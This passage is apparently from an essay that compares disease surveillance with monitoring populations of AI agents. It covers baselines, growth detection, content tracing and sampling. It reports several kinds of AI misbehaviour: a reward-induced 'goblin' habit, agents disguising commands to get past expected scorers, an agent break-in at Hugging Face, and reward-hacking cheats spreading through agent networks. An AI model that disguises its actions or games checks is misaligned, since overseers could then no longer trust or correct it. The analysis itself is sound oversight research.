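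A change of model or product can invalidate a baseline as thoroughly as England's switch from NHS Direct to NHS 111 did, and such changes are much more frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes an accidental example. The word "goblin" seemed to become more common in ChatGPT's responses with successive models. An optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Investigators found that a training reward meant to encourage this personality also favoured text with such words. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the increase was larger after the release of GPT-5.4.

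Those percentages mean that "goblin" was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. If the personality's share of responses had doubled to 5%, total mentions would have risen by about two-thirds without any change in the model. A company can allow for this by keeping a separate baseline for each model and setting, and by running the old and new versions on the same tasks before a release. Simply restarting the baseline after each update would be a mistake, because any bad behaviour the update introduced would then count as normal.

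### How agents differ from patients

Most people with a stomach bug never appear in a health department's data, but a company's logs can in principle record everything its agents do. An investigator can also open a suspect agent's log immediately, while a health department has to try to telephone a patient who has gone home. OpenAI now uses AI models to read the reasoning that agents write as they work, and says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded the system in response to that incident, so the test favours the system.

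Outsiders have much less information and may not even know which activity comes from agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and connect to the internet in the same pattern. A rule based only on this behaviour must flag both or neither. The paper's detector can distinguish them because it also checks whether a program contacts an AI service.

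Even a company's own logs can be misleading. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both may be true, because a log can accurately record a disguised command.

The agents disguised their commands because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. Unlike patients, who do not change their symptoms to stay below an alarm threshold, agents that expect a check may alter whatever they think it measures. The evidence so far concerns scorers, not count-based alarms, and OpenAI found little sign that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. Still, a company would be wise to monitor some counts that agents cannot easily alter, such as traffic recorded by a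 separate firewall.

Many agents also share one model, so they can all change on the same day. If an update gives 2,000 agents the habit in the opening example, the count will probably cross the threshold in the next interval, with no doublings. A common cause is therefore easier to detect than contagion. But sharing a model also undermines the assumption, behind many disease alarms, that separate cases are at least partly independent evidence.

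Examining one copy of the model cannot replace monitoring the population, though. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, a lone agent judged some security warnings almost identically, but those warnings led to very different decisions when agents worked in groups.

Agents also have little history from which to calculate a baseline. England's method for laboratory reports usually uses five years of data, but Moltbook opened only in January 2026. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) repeatedly sampled up to 750 Moltbook posts at a time over two months, converted them into numbers that represent their meaning, and compared the averages at different times. Much of the similarity between averages disappeared within hours. An extended check over about four months found no strong weekly pattern.

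A baseline built around weekdays or seasons might therefore add little on Moltbook. Agents that work for offices could be different, since people give them more to do on weekdays. Kopteva designed the method to measure change, not to raise alarms, but took a useful precaution by fixing the measurements and the comparisons needed to rule out chance before the observations began. Several apparent patterns failed those comparisons.

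### Watching for growth and tracing content

The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium (2021), in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, proposed an alarm for new pathogens that does not require choosing a syndrome in advance. The consortium suggested sequencing all the genetic material in waterways and wastewater and searching for anything that grows exponentially. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Computational threat detection* explains that a pathogen has to become common before it is a serious threat, so sustained growth could reveal one that nobody has seen before.

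A company could apply the same idea by counting every phrase, file name, web address and sequence of tool calls separately. Suppose it tracks a million such features, each of which normally appears ten times per interval, and the new habit always comes with one of them. The company wants no more than about one chance alarm every 20 intervals across all million features. If the counts vary only by chance, each feature's threshold is then 32 appearances. Twenty-two affected agents are enough to raise the count from ten to 32, and the number of affected agents reaches 22 after 4.5 doublings instead of 10.6.

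If the standard deviation is five times what chance alone would produce, as in the opening example, detection takes about 6.4 doublings. That is still much earlier than it would be without separating the new habit from most of the ordinary activity. Requiring the count to rise for several intervals in a row would help distinguish spread from a single burst, but it would delay the alarm somewhat.

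However, growth is a poor sign of harm, because a useful new tool or a news story can also spread exponentially at first, and someone would have to check each one. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, lists sensitivity and false positives as open problems for wastewater sequencing. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* reports that the project has published a way to estimate sensitivity. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* notes that methods based on changes over time are typically more vulnerable to background variation than methods that recognise features of the sequence.

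Content tracing, which follows a behaviour from agent to agent, relies on recognising such features. It starts with a confirmed case and needs no baseline. Investigators identify the file or message that carried the behaviour, find every agent that opened it, and examine those agents. In one of the simulated communities in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, transmission records linked 20 of 23 infected agents to a single starting agent.

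One experiment suggests that tracing the neighbours of known cheats could narrow the search for others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built networks of 256 agents in which agents could cheat to pass an automated check. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Investigators would also have to follow agents that saw the cheat and then moved on to other work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem where there was nothing left to copy. Rejection by an AI reviewer gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after it.

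But 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record also cheated on the new problem. Tracing cannot find these agents, because they did not get the idea from another agent. Tracing can also fail when an agent rewords an idea or reads something outside the company's logs.

Tracing also needs a first case. A random sample of sessions could provide one before the count rises noticeably. Suppose a company has 100,000 agents and 100 of them have the habit, far fewer than the 1,500 the count-based alarm needs. If every session from an affected agent shows the habit, examining about 3,000 randomly chosen agents gives a 95% chance of including at least one that has it. With a judge as accurate as the one in *StepShield*, the company would also have to rule out about 170 false positives.
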